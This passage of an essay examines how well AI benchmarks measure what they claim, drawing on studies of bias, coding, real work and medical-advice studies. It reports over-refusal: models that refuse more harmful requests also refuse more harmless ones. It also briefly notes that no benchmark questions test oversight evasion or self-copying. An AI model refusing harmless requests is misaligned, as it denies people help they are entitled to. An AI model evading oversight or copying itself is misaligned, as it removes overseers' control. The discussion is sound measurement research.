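In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked construct validity with data from 53 models and 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should put models in a similar order. For benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content, the correlations within each group were often close to zero or negative. In one analysis, a shared scoring method predicted the similarity of two benchmarks better than a shared concept did (regression weights of 0.28 and 0.14).

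BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that developers report for a new commercial model, shows how a bias score can partly reflect reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

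Weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are bad, since "safety" may have several parts. For example, Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, much as a detector with a lower confidence threshold finds more real objects but also reports more objects that aren't there. A refusal score on its own leaves out the harmless requests a model refuses, just as recall leaves out a detector's false positives.

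### Scores and real work

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested criterion validity more directly by running 23 models on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight tasks that should draw on the same abilities, such as working out what a speaker implies. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average, compared with 7.7 if the rankings were unrelated. Some pairs agreed well, such as the WinoGrande benchmark and a task about other people's false beliefs, which had a rank correlation of 0.88. The correlation was only 0.35 for a paraphrased version meant to fix WinoGrande's flaws, and repaired benchmarks in general predicted task performance no better than the originals. The tasks are themselves short tests, one with only 31 questions, so some of the differences in rank are noise.

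METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with the decisions of software maintainers, who choose which changes to accept into a project. In the benchmark, models fix real bugs in open-source software, and automated tests check whether the fixes work. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes. After METR adjusted for this, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

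This result concerns how high the scores are. A benchmark could overstate every model's score by 24 points and still rank the models correctly, and METR does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models. Scores can also be too low. OpenAI points out that tests written for one fix can reject another that works, although METR found this for only one of the 27 issues it checked.

Benchmarks built from paid work differ widely in how capable they make models look. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used tasks from 44 occupations and found that the best models were approaching expert quality. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) instead uses entire freelance projects. Even the later model Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on only 15.8% of those, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

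In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as graphic design and research planning, and graded them as they would grade a colleague. The two top-scoring models averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six newer models. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of general capability. Both rounds come from one small employer, which wrote and graded the tasks.

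A likely reason for the gaps is that benchmark tasks are neatly specified. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that a model could take over a whole job. Coverage is also uneven. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) reports systematic mismatches between the work AI agent developers focus on and the work where most labour and economic value lie.

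### When a person acts on the answer

In a car, the planner decides what to do with a detection, whereas a chatbot's user often decides what to do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be relevant and what care to seek. Some participants had help from one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

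| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions in the participant's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Command R+ did worst of the three models alone and best in conversation, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. With only three models and overlapping intervals, these changes in ranking could be due to chance. The overall drop is far too large to be due to chance. Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they chose the right care about as often as that group did. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information.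 Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users were poor at identifying the correct ones.

The two usual inexpensive tests, medical exam questions and simulated patients, would not have revealed this. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with real users' results. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but it didn't do better in the scenarios where people did better.

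These models date from 2024, but a gap remains with newer ones. In 2026 Wu and colleagues gave 101 US physicians access to GPT-5.4 for some of their cases. The physicians' plans improved but still scored below those of leading models working alone, partly because the physicians left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4.

### Who sets the weights

NOHARM is the closest medical counterpart to the danger-weighted detection metrics. For 100 cases based on real consultations, at least three physicians rated how much harm would result from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions. Depending on the AI system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Most of these errors were omissions, and doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

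The main score weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. If it were a simple weighted count of errors, a model with one severe error (24 points) would rank as safer than a model with 30 mild ones (30 points). If a severe error counted 40 times as much as a mild one, the order would reverse. Wu and colleagues chose the weights by searching for a region where small changes hardly affected the ranking. That protects the ranking against small disagreements about the weights, but it isn't evidence that patients would accept 24 mild harms to avoid one severe harm. The physicians also rated only medical harm and left out cost, though a patient who has to pay for an unnecessary scan might want it counted.

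Plain accuracy isn't neutral either, since it weights mild, moderate and severe errors equally, which hardly any doctor would defend. But everyone can see that an accuracy score ignores severity, whereas a single severity-weighted score can hide a debatable judgement about whose harm counts and how much. Publishing a separate count for each severity level lets readers apply their own weights.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

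Everyone agrees that a car should not hit people, researchers can stage thousands of collisions in a simulator, and fleet operators can count crashes per mile. General AI systems have no comparable agreement about harm, no comparable simulator and no comparable count. For example, the same detailed answer about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone in a crisis. The simulated patients were a poor substitute for a driving simulator.

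Developers can count conversations, but the harm often happens later and elsewhere. One participant in the medical study described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the model advised them to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed that advice might never appear in any record linked to the chatbot.

Most of the outcome studies also measure usefulness, which can increase along with harm. A better detector rarely helps anyone cause a crash, but a model that writes better code can also write it for criminals. A higher capability score could therefore come with more harm, depending on who uses the model and what safeguards are in place.

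Question-based AI benchmarks cover severe failures even less well than driving benchmarks do. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Such behaviour would probably show up in long tasks with tools rather than in answers to questions, so the count understates how much testing is possible. But a ranking based on those questions provides no direct evidence about these dangers.

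The practical checks carry over best to one use at a time, where people in the field accept a particular outcome as the measure. For code, the outcome could be whether maintainers merge a fix, and for medical advice, whether patients seek the right care. There is no reason to expect benchmark scores to have the same correlation with both outcomes.

### Broad accuracy as a first filter

An easily obtained general score may be enough to sort weak models from strong ones. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard of language models. Across the 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, so two benchmarks would typically put roughly 80% of model pairs in the same order. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Newer models are better at nearly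 everything, so agreement among models released in the same month is probably lower. The study did not compare the benchmarks with any outcome outside the leaderboard.

Filtering detectors by offline score before driving them in closed loop can save a lot of time. At the speeds Schreier and colleagues reported, scoring 100 detectors offline takes less than seven hours, while driving all of them in closed loop takes 300 days on one graphics card. Driving only the ten with the highest mAP takes 30 days. This filter could discard a detector with an unusual strength, such as MonoDIS on bicycles, so a sensible filter would also keep the best detectors for each kind of vulnerable road user.
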